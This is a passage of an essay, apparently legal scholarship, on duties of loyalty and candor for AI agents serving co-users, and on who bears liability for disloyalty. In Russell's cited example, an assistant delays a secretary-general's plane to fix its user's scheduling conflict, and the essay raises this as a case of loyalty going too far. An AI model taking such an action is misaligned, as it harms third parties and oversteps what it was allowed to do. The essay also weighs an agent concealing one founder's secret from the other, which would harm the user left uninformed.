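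Full loyalty can go too far even when an assistant has only one user. Aguirre and colleagues discuss an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a user has accidentally booked dinner with a visiting secretary-general on the same night as his anniversary dinner with his wife. His assistant resolves the conflict by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues answer that a truly loyal assistant would consider other people because its user would. This answer doesn't help with Ben, who has already decided that his secret matters more than Ana's interest in knowing it.

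Sebastian Benthall and David Shekman proposed more specific duties for fiduciary AI in 2023. Drawing on their work, Kolt describes a duty to inform users of facts that might create a conflict of interest, and a duty not to disclose information against a user's interests. These duties rarely conflict when an agent serves one user, but when it serves two, Ben's message brings them into conflict, just as Rules 1.4 and 1.6 conflict for a lawyer. For agents with several users, Kolt proposes promoting a wide range of interests and values instead of showing single-minded loyalty. An agent that did this would still have to decide whether to tell Ana about the job.

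Lange derives duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candor from what a company leads its users to expect. An assistant that presents itself as acting for the user invites the user to rely on it, and he argues that this can bind the company even if its terms of service disclaim any such duty. He sets a threshold that depends on what the company built the assistant for, how much users disclose to it, and how long the company expects them to keep using it. An agent that drafts one agreement in two weeks might fall below that threshold, whereas a lawyer owes Ana full loyalty from the first day, however short the matter.

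In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized an earlier form of the idea, law professor Jack Balkin's proposal to treat online platforms as "information fiduciaries". In Lange's summary, they objected that these companies' conflicts of interest are structural, that nobody could enforce the duties at such a scale, and that the fiduciary label might displace stronger regulation. Kolt quotes their warning that a fiduciary with "sharply opposed loyalties teeters on the edge of contradiction." Lange replies that his version covers fewer relationships, concentrates on how companies organize themselves and would supplement regulation.

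The warning about opposed loyalties is less damaging to the co-client rules than it looks. The rules require a joint lawyer to withdraw when the clients' interests become irreconcilable, and an agent can withdraw too. Khan and Pozen's objection about enforcement is much harder to answer, both for Lange's proposal and for the founders' protocol.

### Who pays when an agent is disloyal

Most of the penalties that restrain lawyers have no equivalent for an agent. Ana could ask a judge to remove her former lawyer from Ben's lawsuit, but no judge checks which software Ben uses to prepare for it. A lawyer who kept Ben's secret might forfeit $2,000 of the fee, but if the founders pay $30 a month for the agent and the drafting takes two months, the most they could recover is $60. An agent also has no license to lose. Kolt points out that fines and imprisonment cannot deter a program that values neither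 money nor freedom. Programming it to care about its own money would give it the self-interest that duties of loyalty are meant to control.

Under current American law, an AI agent is not itself liable. According to the Restatement of agency law (2006), computer programs cannot currently be agents in the legal sense and are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them." Kolt describes this as the apparent consensus, though some scholars dispute it. Any claim must therefore be against a person or a company. Several may share responsibility, including the model's developer, the company that runs the agent and the user, but how liability is divided among them is unsettled. Riedl and Desai say it is unresolved whether liability for disloyalty extends to the company that trained or deployed the agent.

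The Restatement's phrase works when one person uses a tool and a stranger gets hurt, but it is of little use to co-users. If the agent hides Ben's job from Ana, it is an instrument of both of them, and the phrase doesn't settle whether its silence is his act, hers or the company's.

The claim is easiest to imagine when the agent favored its own company. Aguirre and colleagues suggested in 2020 that regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission could treat an undisclosed conflict as a deceptive or unfair trade practice. They expected little from contract law unless a statute required companies to promise loyalty, because terms like "best interest" are hard to define.

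If the agent instead kept Ben's secret, Ana's clearest claim would probably be against Ben, who hid the job. If a lawyer had kept the secret, she could also sue the lawyer for breaching a settled duty to keep her informed. To win the same claim against the company, she would first have to persuade a court that it owed her such a duty, perhaps using Lange's argument about reliance. She might have a stronger case if the company had promised her the protocol in writing, because she could then sue for breach of that promise.

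Riedl and Desai note that a bank can often reverse a purchase an agent made without authority, but nothing can reverse a disclosure. If the agent wrongly tells Ana something irrelevant to her agreement with Ben, he can only ask for compensation.

A company might still adopt the protocol to protect itself. Riedl and Desai cite eBay, which spent almost $20 million a year on an anti-counterfeiting system it wasn't required to build. They credit that system for eBay's court victory over the jeweler Tiffany. A judge might not give the same credit here, because counterfeiting and loyalty are different problems.

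Ana would have one advantage over a client who sues a lawyer, because an agent can keep a complete record of what it told each founder and when. But the company holding that record would be the defendant, so each founder has good reason to ask for a copy as soon as the agent stops.
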